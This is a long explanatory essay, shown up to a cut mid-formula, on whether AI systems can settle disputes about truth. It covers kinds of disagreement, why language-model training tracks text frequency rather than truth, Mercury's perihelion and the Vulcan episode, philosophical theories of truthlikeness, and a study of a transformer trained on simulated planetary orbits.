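# Can an AI settle disputes about truth, or tell when a human is wrong?

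## What it takes to settle a dispute about truth

People now ask language models about disputed claims. A language model is a program that developers train to predict text, which lets it answer questions and write arguments. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, reports that judges and legislators openly acknowledge using artificial intelligence (AI) to draft opinions and shape statutes. Language models learn mostly from human writing, which contains mistakes, so it is not obvious that they can tell which of two disagreeing people is right.

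Suppose two friends disagree about whether a daily glass of red wine protects the heart. One has read for years that moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks than people who drink nothing. The other has read that those studies were misleading. They ask a language model, which answers that the protective effect probably does not exist. The answer's speed and fluency give them little reason to accept it. A better reason might be the model's record on similar questions, if anyone has measured it, or evidence the friends can inspect themselves.

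### Two meanings of "settle"

Settling a dispute can mean finding the right answer, or getting the parties to accept an answer and stop arguing. A coin toss can end a quarrel over who pays for dinner without anyone finding anything out, and an astronomer can be right about the Earth's motion while most colleagues still reject the idea.

Avery's essay centers on a similar division between "easy" and "hard" problems of AI in law. The easy problems, which include accuracy, transparency and accountability, may be very difficult, but one can imagine what a solution would look like. The hard problem is legitimacy, meaning whether law that a machine wrote or substantially shaped can have the authority that people grant to law made by humans. Making the machine more accurate would not by itself settle that question.

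Some survey evidence addresses whether people would accept a machine's ruling, which is a different question from whether they should. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* reports, from two independent samples, that acceptance of AI adjudication depends on the content of the legal dispute as well as on the person answering. Acceptance differed between interpersonal and institutional disputes. The study presents this as initial evidence, and it measures only willingness, so people may welcome a machine in the same cases where it performs badly.

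### What the parties disagree about

The wine quarrel could be about several things, including a checkable fact such as how many people in a particular study had heart attacks. Looking up the number in the study's tables would settle that. A language model can still get such a fact wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong.

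Or the friends might agree on every number but interpret the numbers differently. Some people who don't drink gave up alcohol because they were already ill, so comparing moderate drinkers with abstainers can make wine look better for health than it is. Two competent people can weigh the evidence and still disagree about how much of the difference between the groups this explains.

They might also be arguing about a word. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in the disputed sentence. His best-known example comes from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of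 the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. Everyone agrees about who moved where. In the wine case, the parties could likewise mean different things by "moderate".

Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about a word by banning the word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Almotahari (2019) recalls students and faculty arguing heatedly over whether the footballer Luis Suárez "cheated" when he handled the ball to stop a last-minute goal against Ghana at the 2010 World Cup. Without the word "cheated", they can still describe the handball, the rule and the penalty. If they then agree on everything, the dispute was about a word. If they still disagree about whether Suárez did something shameful, it was about values. Oktar and Sucholutsky (2023) draw a related distinction, for both people and artificial agents, between judging the same object differently and representing it differently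 in the first place.

People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about values. The friends may accept the same estimate of what wine does to the heart and to the risk of cancer, and still differ on whether the pleasure is worth it. Many real disputes involve facts, definitions and values at once. When a family and a doctor disagree about whether further treatment of a dying patient is futile, they may differ about the odds of recovery, what "futile" means, and what a few more weeks of life are worth. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a tool that would list the common and opposing positions, the key points of contention and any factual errors. Such a list could shorten the argument considerably, but the family and the doctor would still have to judge how much a small chance of recovery is worth.

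The most direct argument that these differences matter for machines comes from law. Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024), in *A complexity science approach to law and governance*, summarise a paper by Niblett and Yoon, *AI and the nature of disagreement*, which argues that the source of a disagreement may determine how far AI can help resolve it. Niblett and Yoon distinguish disputes over the facts of a case, over which rule governs it, and over how a rule applies to agreed facts. They expect AI to help most with the last kind.

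Suppose a tenant claims to have phoned the landlord in March about a leak, and the landlord denies it. A program could have processed every published decision on leaks and still have no information about that call, because the evidence is private. If both agree that the call took place and dispute only whether a phone call counts as "notice" under the lease, public records of past decisions bear directly on the question. This second dispute is about a word, but the parties cannot set it aside because, as Chalmers points out, the meaning of a word can decide whether someone has broken a law or kept a contract.

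Niblett and Yoon did not test their argument with an experiment, but some results fit it. Vivo and colleagues report that Nay and colleagues tested language models on newly generated tax problems, where each question stated all the facts and exactly one of the listed answers was correct. The models were highly accurate, though not yet at the level of expert tax lawyers. The strongest was GPT-4, now several generations old. Real clients seldom state all the relevant facts at the start. *Fact construction as a missing layer in legal AI* notes that clients may not know which facts matter and may disclose them gradually, while many tests of legal AI assume the facts are already available.

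### How a language model learns from text

How a language model can contribute to these disputes depends first on its training. Developers feed it text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. The developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of text.

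A small calculation shows where truth enters, or rather that it does not. Imagine a sentence about wine and heart attacks that can end in only two ways, and suppose that 70 per cent of the texts say that wine lowers the risk and 30 per cent say that it does not. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "lowers". The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that came next, so the average penalty is

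−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log (1 − *q*).

This penalty is smallest where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.7. The best prediction therefore matches the proportions in the text, regardless of how wine affects the heart. Real models also use the surrounding words, so the same model may give different odds after the opening of a cardiology review than after the opening of a wine advertisement. A model can thus learn a good deal about which kinds of writer make which claims, but the penalty still measures how well its predictions match the text.

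OpenAI likewise notes that the statements in the training text are not labeled "true" or "false", and that the model is given only examples of fluent language. A textbook may state Newton's law of gravity, which is strictly false but very accurate within limits, as plainly as it states the boiling point of water, and a website may state a popular myth just as plainly. The training text also includes corrections, but the training penalty does not favor them over the errors they correct.

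A model trained on a well-labelled collection would still make some mistakes. With enough text, it learns the consistent patterns of spelling and rarely misspells. But no pattern predicts a stranger's birthday, so the model can only guess it unless the date appears often enough in the text.

After this first stage, developers usually adjust the model using human judgements of its answers. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) examines how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a 2022 model. Forty English-speaking workers compared sample answers and marked the best, under instructions to favour helpful, truthful and harmless ones. OpenAI acknowledged significant disagreement among them in its notes. This stage does add something like a label for truth, but the label records what a rater believed to be true.

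### The reference standard

To find out whether a model's verdicts are any good, a tester compares them with a reference standard, the set of answers that count as correct for the purposes of the test. AI developers often call it "ground truth". The choice of score matters even when nobody questions those answers. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI compared two of its models from 2025:

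| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |

The o4-mini model answers slightly more questions correctly than the other model, but when it gives an answer, that answer is wrong about three times in four, compared with a little over half the time for the other model. The difference arises because the other model more often abstains, or declines to answer when the evidence is insufficient. For someone trying to settle a dispute, a confident guess is worse than no verdict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's post, that the usual training and testing procedures reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

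All these percentages depend on the answer key being right, and people write answer keys. Munn and colleagues stress that a development team decides how to define the problem and what an ideal solution is, so "ground truth" already contains human choices. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) argues that standard practice tends to disregard disagreement among the people who label the data. A developer who keeps only the majority's label makes a contested question look settled, and then marks a model wrong for giving the minority's answer.

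Knowing whether a judge is reliable seems to require a list of correct answers to compare the judge with, but drawing up that list requires a reliable judge. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and ancient sceptics pressed it. Some philosophers still think scepticism is the best response to disagreement. Machuca takes a sceptical stance in *Disagreement*, though he concedes that few of his colleagues share it.

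People can sometimes get around this difficulty. United Nations University's *When We Let Machines Decide What’s True* (2026), an article by Tshilidzi Marwala, points to metrology, the science of measurement. A buyer can trust that a tablet contains 100 milligrams of aspirin because the calibration of the maker's instruments can be traced, step by step, to a common standard and finally to a definition of the unit that countries have agreed on. For other questions, checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone who could never find the factors of a large number can multiply two proposed factors together, and anyone can wait to see whether it rains tomorrow. The claim about wine has no such shortcut, and neither do most claims that people argue about for long.

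### Three views of what a machine can correct

Munn and colleagues argue that a machine trained on human text can only repeat human opinion. The more often a claim appears in the training data, the more likely the model is to repeat it. In one study they cite, a model often predicted common names such as "America" where the right answer was Namibia, which was rare in the data. A model may produce true claims this way, but it has "no procedure for verification" because it has nothing outside the data to check them against. They imagine a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500, which would keep repeating that the Sun circles the Earth and never arrive at Copernicus's theory.

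The example is strong but not conclusive. Archimedes had recorded Aristarchus's proposal that the Earth circles the Sun, so the right idea was in the written record, although its frequency there would have given no reason to favor it. The argument also dates from January 2023 and concerns models that only produced text. Many later systems can search for documents or run a program and use the result, which weakens the claim that a model has no access to anything beyond its training data.

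A more hopeful view is that comparing many fallible sources can correct their mistakes. Its classic defender is John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* is the basis of Cosmos Institute's *AI doesn’t seek truth, people do*. Mill held that people can correct their errors through discussion as well as experience. People are poor at finding faults in their own reasoning because they select the evidence that fits, while an opponent has a motive to look for the evidence they left out. Comparison can also reveal errors that a reader of one text alone might never suspect, because if two texts contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. A machine that can compare millions of texts should find many such contradictions.

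Mill was writing about people, and Cosmos Institute does not extend his argument to machines. It says an AI helps when it brings disagreements into the open and does harm when it acts as an oracle whose answers nobody can contest. Comparing sources also fails when they share a mistake. If a thousand pages copied the same error from one book, their agreement adds no evidence, and a program that counts them will measure only consensus. Mill's campaign for women's suffrage shows how long a shared error can last. In 1867 he proposed replacing "man" with "person" in the bill that extended the vote. The amendment failed, although the debate forced his opponents to defend their position in public, and women's suffrage took another fifty years to become law.

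Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an AI must test ideas against the world. In their example, an AI trained on human thoughts and expert answers five thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things, and one trained three hundred years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton say an AI that cannot do the same will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Human ratings do not solve the problem, because raters who judge an answer before seeing its consequences will mark down good ideas they fail to appreciate.

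Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system, which accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. The "world" here is software whose response does not depend on anyone's opinion of the theorem. Few disputes have such a checker. Silver and Sutton list many other signals that could serve, from heart rates to exam results, and they include a person's report that a cake tasted good. But no such measurement shows whether women should have had the vote in 1867.

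Mill had also anticipated part of the case for experiment but thought it incomplete: "There must be discussion, to show how experience is to be interpreted." A trial that randomly assigned people to drink wine or abstain for ten years would remove the worry about abstainers who were already ill, but the two friends could still argue about whether the volunteers were like them.

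## Newton's gravity and the orbit of Mercury

Isaac Newton published his law of gravity in 1687. Under this law, any two bodies attract each other with a force that increases with their masses and decreases with the square of the distance between them. Engineers still use it, although physicists have known for more than a century that it is not exactly true. There are good grounds for physics books to present the law as fact in one chapter and as superseded in another, as they do.

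If two people argue about whether Newton's law of gravity is right, answering only "true" or "false" will mislead one of them. A useful answer has to include how large the law's errors are and where they occur. Astronomers got the first good measurement of such an error from Mercury's orbit.

### The drift of Mercury's orbit

Mercury orbits the Sun in an ellipse, and the point nearest the Sun is called the perihelion. Under Newton's law, the perihelion would stay in the same place if Mercury were the only planet and the Sun were perfectly round. The other planets also pull on Mercury, so the ellipse slowly turns. Astronomers measure this turning in arcseconds (″), each 1/3,600 of a degree.

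The best measurement comes from radio signals exchanged with MESSENGER, a spacecraft that orbited Mercury. In *Precession of Mercury's Perihelion from Ranging to the MESSENGER Spacecraft*, Park, Folkner and colleagues (2017) put the total drift at 575.3100 ± 0.0015″ a century. To find each planet's contribution, they set its mass to zero in their calculation and noted how much the drift changed.

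| Cause | Drift (″ per century) |
|---|---|
| Venus | 277.4 |
| Jupiter | 154.0 |
| Earth and Moon | 90.9 |
| Saturn | 7.3 |
| Mars | 2.5 |
| Other Newtonian causes, such as the Sun's slight flattening | 0.2 |
| Effects of general relativity | 43.0 |
| Total | 575.3 |

Newton's law accounts for about 532″ of the total and leaves about 43″ unexplained. Mercury circles the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the unexplained part is about 8 parts in 100 million of its motion. But the error accumulates, and after a hundred years the perihelion is nearly 10,000 kilometres from where Newton's law puts it, about twice the width of the planet.

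Astronomers took a long time to notice such a small error because their own mistakes were much larger. They tested their tables of Mercury's motion by predicting its transits, when it crosses the face of the Sun. The prediction for 1707 was off by a day. In 1786 Mercury was still on the Sun 53 minutes after the predicted time, by which time all but one of the astronomers in Paris had left their telescopes. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier predicted the transit of 1845 to within 16 seconds, but even that error troubled him enough to stop the printing of his tables.

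Urbain Le Verrier published a new analysis of Mercury's orbit in 1859. He calculated that the other known planets should turn Mercury's perihelion by 527″ a century, but it turned by 38″ more. Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer, repeated the work in 1882 and corrected the excess to 43″.

### The search for Vulcan

Le Verrier had earlier faced a similar problem with Uranus, which had strayed from its predicted path. He assumed that Newton's law was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Ridpath (2016), in *From the Editor*, calls this a spectacular vindication of Newtonian dynamics. His editorial introduces a history of the Mercury problem by William Sheehan and Tony Misch, who describe Le Verrier's second use of this reasoning and its result.

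This time the unseen mass had to lie between Mercury and the Sun. Le Verrier calculated that a single planet there would need about as much mass as Mercury, and doubted that observers could have missed such a bright object during total eclipses. He thought a ring of small bodies was more likely. Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to say he had seen a small round dot cross the Sun on 26 March 1859. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* recounts how Le Verrier travelled to the village unannounced, questioned the doctor for an hour and left convinced. Within a week he had calculated an orbit of just under 20 days, and by early 1860 the new planet had been named Vulcan.

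The idea led to predictions that observers could check. Another astronomer, Radau, calculated that Vulcan would cross the Sun between 29 March and 7 April 1860, but observers in Victoria, Sydney and Madras watched for it and saw nothing. Observers did not see it during the eclipses of 1860, 1868 or 1869 either. Lescarbault's object, even if real, was also too small to explain all of Mercury's drift.

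Astronomers seemed to find Vulcan once more, during the eclipse of 1878. James Craig Watson, an experienced discoverer of asteroids, reported two unknown objects near the Sun, and Lewis Swift reported another from Denver. Watson welcomed Swift's report as corroboration, but after both men corrected their positions, the objects no longer matched and the reports no longer supported each other. Watson's rival Christian Peters argued that Watson had marked the positions hastily, in poor light, on cardboard circles, and had recorded two ordinary stars. Both observers had been looking for Vulcan, which made their initial agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. In 1908, astronomers using cameras from the Lick Observatory in California photographed 300 stars around the eclipsed Sun, all of them already known.

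Some astronomers tried to change the law instead. Asaph Hall proposed in 1894 that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than exactly 2, a number he chose to fit Mercury's orbit. A power of 2 + *δ* rotates a nearly circular orbit by *δ*/2 of a full turn per revolution, and half of 0.00000016 is 8 parts in 100 million, which matches the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. But the same power would have to apply to every other orbit, and Sheehan and Misch report that it gave unacceptable results for the Moon.

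### Einstein's answer

In general relativity, the theory that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, gravity is not a force. Mass curves space and time, and a planet follows the straightest available path through them. Einstein (1915), in *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, derived an extra turn of the ellipse on each orbit, in radians, of

*ε* = 24π³*a*² / [*T*²*c*²(1 − *e*²)],

where *a* is half the length of the ellipse, *T* the time of one orbit, *e* the eccentricity (how far the ellipse departs from a circle) and *c* the speed of light. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and 415 orbits give 43″. Einstein compared this with an unexplained drift of 45″, give or take 5″. According to the editors' notes to *Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, published values at the time ranged from 41″ to 45″.

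Hall's power had also produced 43″, but Einstein's formula has no number that he could adjust to fit. It uses only the orbit's size, period and shape and the speed of light, all of which astronomers had measured for other reasons. The match was not guaranteed either, since in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso had done the same calculation with an earlier version of the theory and obtained only 18″.

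The formula agreed less well with the accepted figures for other planets. Astronomers put the Earth's unexplained drift at 11″ a century, where the formula gave 4″, and Mars's at 9″, where it gave 1″. Einstein doubted the astronomers' figures because these orbits are almost circular, which makes it hard to find the point nearest the Sun and harder still to see it move. He concluded that observation had established the effect only for Mercury, and left the final decision to the astronomers. Later measurements supported the formula, which gives 3.84″ for the Earth and 8.62″ for Venus. Someone who had checked the formula against the astronomers' 11″ for the Earth in 1915 would have marked a correct prediction wrong.

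### The size of the error at different speeds

Newton's law of gravity belongs to a wider theory of motion, and Einstein's work corrected the rest of that theory too. A body of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has, in Newton's theory, a momentum of *mv*. In relativity its momentum is *γmv*, where

*γ* = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

Newton's figure is therefore too low by a fraction *γ* − 1 of itself. At speeds far below that of light, this fraction is very close to *v*²/2*c*², so doubling the speed quadruples it.

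| Moving body | Speed | Error in Newton's momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 250 m/s | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Earth in its orbit | 30 km/s | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mercury in its orbit | 48 km/s | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Body at a tenth of light speed | 30,000 km/s | 0.5% |
| Body at half of light speed | 150,000 km/s | 15% |

For the airliner the error is about a third of a trillionth, far less than anyone's uncertainty about the weight of the luggage. At half the speed of light, it would ruin most calculations. (The shortcut *v*²/2*c*² gives only 12.5 per cent there, so it is an approximation that fails at high speed as well.)

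A law like this is approximate, meaning that it is strictly false but gives answers within a known error in a known range of conditions. Its range of validity is the set of conditions in which the error stays below a stated size, so the range depends on the size chosen. Newton's formula for momentum is accurate to within 1 per cent at speeds up to about 42,000 kilometres a second, but to within one part in a million only up to about 420 kilometres a second.

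The error in Newton's prediction for Mercury's orbit also depends on speed. Einstein's extra turn is a fraction 3(*v*/*c*)²/(1 − *e*²) of each revolution, where *v* is the planet's average speed, so it is larger for fast planets near the Sun than for slow, distant ones. Le Verrier had applied a law that worked very well for Uranus to a planet that moves several times faster. Newton's law makes much larger errors for some orbits outside the solar system. Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor studied a pair of massive stars whose orbits bring them as close together as the radius of the Sun. As general relativity predicts, their ellipse turns by 4.23 degrees a year, some 35,000 times faster than Mercury's leftover drift.

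### Degrees of error

A student of English literature once wrote to the writer Isaac Asimov, arguing that people in every century have thought they understood the universe and have always been wrong, so modern knowledge must be wrong too. Asimov (1989) replied in *The Relativity of Wrong* that some wrong theories are more wrong than others, and used the shape of the Earth to explain why.

Isaac Asimov's "The Relativity of Wrong" compares theories of the Earth's shape by how far the ground curves away from a straight line over a mile. The curvature is zero on a flat Earth and about 8 inches on a sphere. The real Earth bulges at the equator because it spins, so its diameter is 44 kilometres greater there than from pole to pole, and its curvature varies between 7.973 and 8.027 inches per mile. Satellite measurements in 1958 also revealed a slight pear shape, which changes the curvature by millionths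 of an inch. The flat-Earth theory is therefore off by about 8 inches per mile and the spherical theory by less than 0.03 inches, so the flat-Earth error is about 300 times larger.

Treating the Earth as flat also works over short distances. A builder laying out a garden can ignore the curvature. But the surface drops below a level line by an amount that grows with the square of the distance, reaching about 67 feet over 10 miles, enough to hide the hull of a ship. A navigator who assumes the Earth is flat will get lost crossing an ocean.

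Asimov concluded that "theories are not so much wrong as incomplete." That describes the change from a spherical Earth to a slightly flattened one better than it describes some of his other examples. He pointed out that a flat Earth must either go on forever or have an edge, and neither is even slightly true. Similarly, Newton's theory predicts planetary positions almost perfectly, but if Einstein is right, it is mistaken in treating gravity as a force acting between distant bodies. Asimov could rank theories of the Earth's shape because he compared them on one quantity. It is harder to explain what makes a whole theory, with all its claims, closer to the truth than another.

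### Popper's definition and its failure

Philosophers call this closeness truthlikeness, or verisimilitude. The philosopher of science Karl Popper was the first to try to define it. He thought that scientific theories are probably all false but that science makes progress, so he needed some false theories to be better than others. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes him as wanting to be able to say "without fear of talking nonsense" that Einstein's theory of gravity is probably not true either but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's.

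The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) introduces the idea with the number of planets. There are eight, so "there are nine planets" is false, but it is much closer to the truth than "there are nine billion planets". Truthlikeness also differs from probability. "The number of planets is zero or more" is certain to be true but nearly useless to anyone who wants to know how many there are.

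Popper's definition uses a theory's consequences, meaning every statement that follows logically from it. Some are true and some are false. He counted theory *A* as closer to the truth than theory *B* if

- every true consequence of *B* is also a consequence of *A*,
- every false consequence of *A* is also a consequence of *B*, and
- at least one of the two theories has a consequence of the relevant kind that the other lacks.

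In other words, *A* must gain truths without gaining falsehoods, or lose falsehoods without losing truths.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that no false theory can meet this standard against another false theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why Popper’s definition of truthlikeness fails* begins with the case in which a true statement *a* follows from *A* but not from *B*. Since *A* is false, it also has some false consequence *f*. The statement "*a* and *f*" follows from *A*, and it is false because *f* is. It cannot follow from *B*, because then *a* would too. So *A* also has a false consequence that *B* lacks.

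Now suppose that *A* loses a falsehood, so some false statement *g* follows from *B* but not from *A*. Let *f* again be a false consequence of *A*. The statement "if *f*, then *g*" is true, because logicians count it as true whenever *f* is false. It follows from *B* because *g* does. It does not follow from *A*, because *A* implies *f* and would then imply *g* too. So *A* has lost a truth along with the falsehood.

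The result means that if Newton's and Einstein's theories are both false, Popper's definition cannot rank Einstein's higher, as he had wanted, or rank a spherical Earth above a flat one. Popper later wrote that he had accepted the criticism within minutes. He was tempted to count only true consequences, but then anyone could improve a false theory by adding an arbitrary claim to it. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets", because it implies everything the shorter claim implies and more.

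### Tichý's weather and Miller's reply

Tichý proposed counting a theory's mistakes on basic points instead. Suppose the weather has only three features: hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. In fact it is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of "cold, rainy, windy" makes one mistake, "cold, dry, windy" makes two, and "cold, dry, still" makes three. Almost anyone would call the forecast with one mistake the best. Popper's definition does not rank it above the others, because each forecast has 64 true consequences and 64 false ones if we count statements that mean the same thing as one.

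One natural way to score a vaguer forecast is to average the number of mistakes across the possibilities it covers. "Hot and dry" leaves the wind open, so it covers one possibility with one mistake and another with two, and scores 1.5. "Hot or cold" covers all eight possibilities and also scores 1.5. The false forecast "hot, rainy, still" scores 1, so it rightly counts as closer to the truth than "hot or cold", which is true but empty. Under Popper's definition, and some later ones, no false theory can be closer to the truth than an empty truth, so Newton's theory would be no closer than "it is raining or it is not".

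Averaging also gives odd results, since a true statement can score worse after someone makes it more informative. Other rules avoid this fault but have different ones. One ranks "cold, dry, still" above "cold and dry", although the extra detail is wrong.

Miller raised a deeper objection using two new weather words. Weather is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. It is "arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Together with "hot", these words can describe all the weather that the old words could. The table shows the number of mistakes in each vocabulary.

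| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | 0 | Hot, minnesotan, arizonan | 0 |
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, minnesotan, not arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, minnesotan, arizonan | 1 |

The ranking has reversed, although the weather and the forecasts are the same. We can't dismiss the new words as artificial combinations of the old ones, because someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if minnesotan" and would find our vocabulary equally artificial.

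One reply is that some words pick out real features of the world and others do not. Rain fills buckets whether the day is hot or cold, but it is hard to think of anything hot rain and cold drought have in common. On this view, science gradually discovers which features are real, and we should count only mistakes about those. But people may not yet know which features are real. If they have learned only that it is raining, they can conclude that "cold, rainy, windy" is closer to the truth than "cold, dry, windy" in the ordinary vocabulary, but not in Miller's. The reply can still work if there is evidence about which features are real, such as whether they cause anything.

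Tichý himself gave a different reply in 1978. He denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. In the ordinary one, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" differ in one respect, while their supposed translations differ in all three. If a possibility is defined partly by its distance from other possibilities, the translations fail. This reply saves the method of counting differences, but it has a serious drawback, because people who use different basic concepts can then no longer compare their theories.

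Other philosophers stayed closer to Popper and restricted which consequences count. Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025) describes proposals that compare only the axioms of two theories, or only the consequences that follow by relevant kinds of inference. But someone has to choose what is relevant, and that choice again depends on the language. Oddie (2013) proved in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude* that a strong version of the mistake-counting approach cannot adopt the requirements of the approaches descended from Popper's without bringing back Popper's original problem.

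After half a century of work, philosophers have not agreed on a general measure of how close a theory is to the truth. It still makes sense to say that Newton's theory is closer to the truth than the flat Earth theory, just as people could recognise a sick child before they had defined "healthy". But if a human or an AI says that a theory is "80 per cent true", there is no accepted scale for that number.

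### Whether success shows that a theory is nearly true

Many philosophers think the success of science is evidence that its theories are close to the truth. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that it would be a miracle if theories predicted so much so well without being at least approximately true. For example, Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune there. It is hard to believe that a theory with no connection to how planets really move could have led to that discovery.

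Larry Laudan, another American philosopher, replied in 1981 with a list of once-successful theories that scientists have since abandoned. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, held that light is a wave in an invisible substance called the ether. In 1818 Siméon Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot, but physicists now believe there is no ether. If a theory can pass such a test even though its central object does not exist, success is a poor guide to whether today's theories are true. Laudan also complained that his opponents could not define "approximately true", a fair complaint after 1974.

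Defenders of Putnam's argument usually answer that a theory's success supports only the parts needed for that success. Fresnel needed his equations for waves, and later physics kept equations of the same form but dropped the ether. Critics object that the needed parts are easy to identify only in hindsight. Fresnel's contemporaries would probably have said that waves obviously need something to travel in.

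Newton's case favours a modest version of the argument. Relativity explains why his theory succeeded, so no miracle was needed. When speeds are low and gravity is weak, *γ* is almost exactly 1, and Einstein's equations give nearly the same answers as Newton's. But Le Verrier's success with Neptune also made him confident that Vulcan existed, and he was wrong. Success with Uranus was good evidence that Newton's law gives accurate orbits under similar conditions. It was much weaker evidence about orbits close to the Sun, and weaker still about what gravity is. Likewise, a neural network's good predictions of orbits do not show that it has found the law behind them.

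### The form of a good verdict

Suppose a physics teacher says that Newton's law is true and a student says that Einstein proved it false. A good verdict would give the size of the error in Newton's law and the range in which it stays small. Newton's theory gives an airliner's momentum with an error of less than one part in a trillion. It misses 43″ per century of the drift in Mercury's orbit, which matters for steering a spacecraft there but not for finding the planet in the evening sky. For Hulse and Taylor's pair of stars, it misses several degrees of drift a year, so an astronomer should use general relativity. The teacher and the student can both accept all of this, and may then have nothing left to argue about.

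A verdict in this form does not need a general measure of truthlikeness, because it specifies a quantity, such as a momentum or the drift of an orbit. If the parties care about different quantities, they will need more than one verdict. Some claims should simply be called false. Vulcan, the planet Lescarbault claimed to have seen, does not exist, so there is no range of speeds in which his claim is a good approximation.

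The judge also doesn't have to know the final truth. General relativity may turn out to be an approximation too, but Newton's law would still be off by about 43″ a century for Mercury, because astronomers measured that error against the planet's actual motion. Newcomb had the figure in 1882, 33 years before general relativity. A careful judge that year could have reported that Newton's law was extremely accurate for the outer planets and off by 43″ a century for Mercury. The judge should have abstained if asked whether the cause was an unseen planet, a cloud of dust or a fault in the law.

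## A neural network trained on planetary orbits

Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan because he trusted a law outside the range where observations had confirmed it. Most disputes carry the same risk, because people tend to argue about cases nobody has observed yet, such as a new drug or next year's budget. Researchers already try to use predictive AI systems this way, for example to estimate the properties of chemical compounds nobody has made, according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* A good record on past cases is reassuring about new ones only if the system has found a rule that also holds for them.

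Kepler's and Newton's work illustrates the difference. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very well, but they applied only to orbits. Newton's law of gravitation gave the same ellipses and much more. For example, it accounted for most of the drift in Mercury's orbit, while someone who only knew how to continue an ellipse would have expected no drift.

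In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law of gravity. A neural network is a program with many internal numbers that are adjusted during training. Language models are neural networks too, but this one learned only from the positions of planets, not from text.

### Ten million solar systems

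Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of all the bodies every week in half the systems and every six months in the rest. To turn positions into something like words, they divided each coordinate's range of 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 2.1 million kilometres wide. The network read the list of bins and learned to predict the next entry, as a language model predicts the next word.

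The network was a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It had 109 million adjustable numbers, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the units the network reads and predicts.

The network's predictions for new solar systems scored above 0.9999 on *R*², the usual measure, where 1 means perfect and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Repeating a planet's last position would also score well, because planets do not move far in a week. But compared with that method, the network's average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

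### The inductive bias probe

Two networks can make equally good predictions for different reasons, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network generalised from a small amount of new information. A learner with only a few examples has to guess how the pattern continues, and the kind of guess it tends to make is called its inductive bias. A physicist would guess in terms of masses, distances and velocities.

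In Newton's theory, those quantities make up the state of a system, and the state determines everything that happens next. The probe tests whether the network's guesses depend on the state:

1. The researchers choose a quantity that a simple formula gives from the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. They train a copy of the network a little further on those examples, a step called fine-tuning.
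3. The copy then predicts the quantity for a fixed set of other orbits.
4. They repeat this with new quantities until they have 100 copies.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of orbits. If two orbits have similar states, each copy should give them similar values.

For two inputs *x* and *x*′, the similarity score is

−(1/100) Σ [*m*ₖ(*x*) − *m*ₖ(*x*′)]²,

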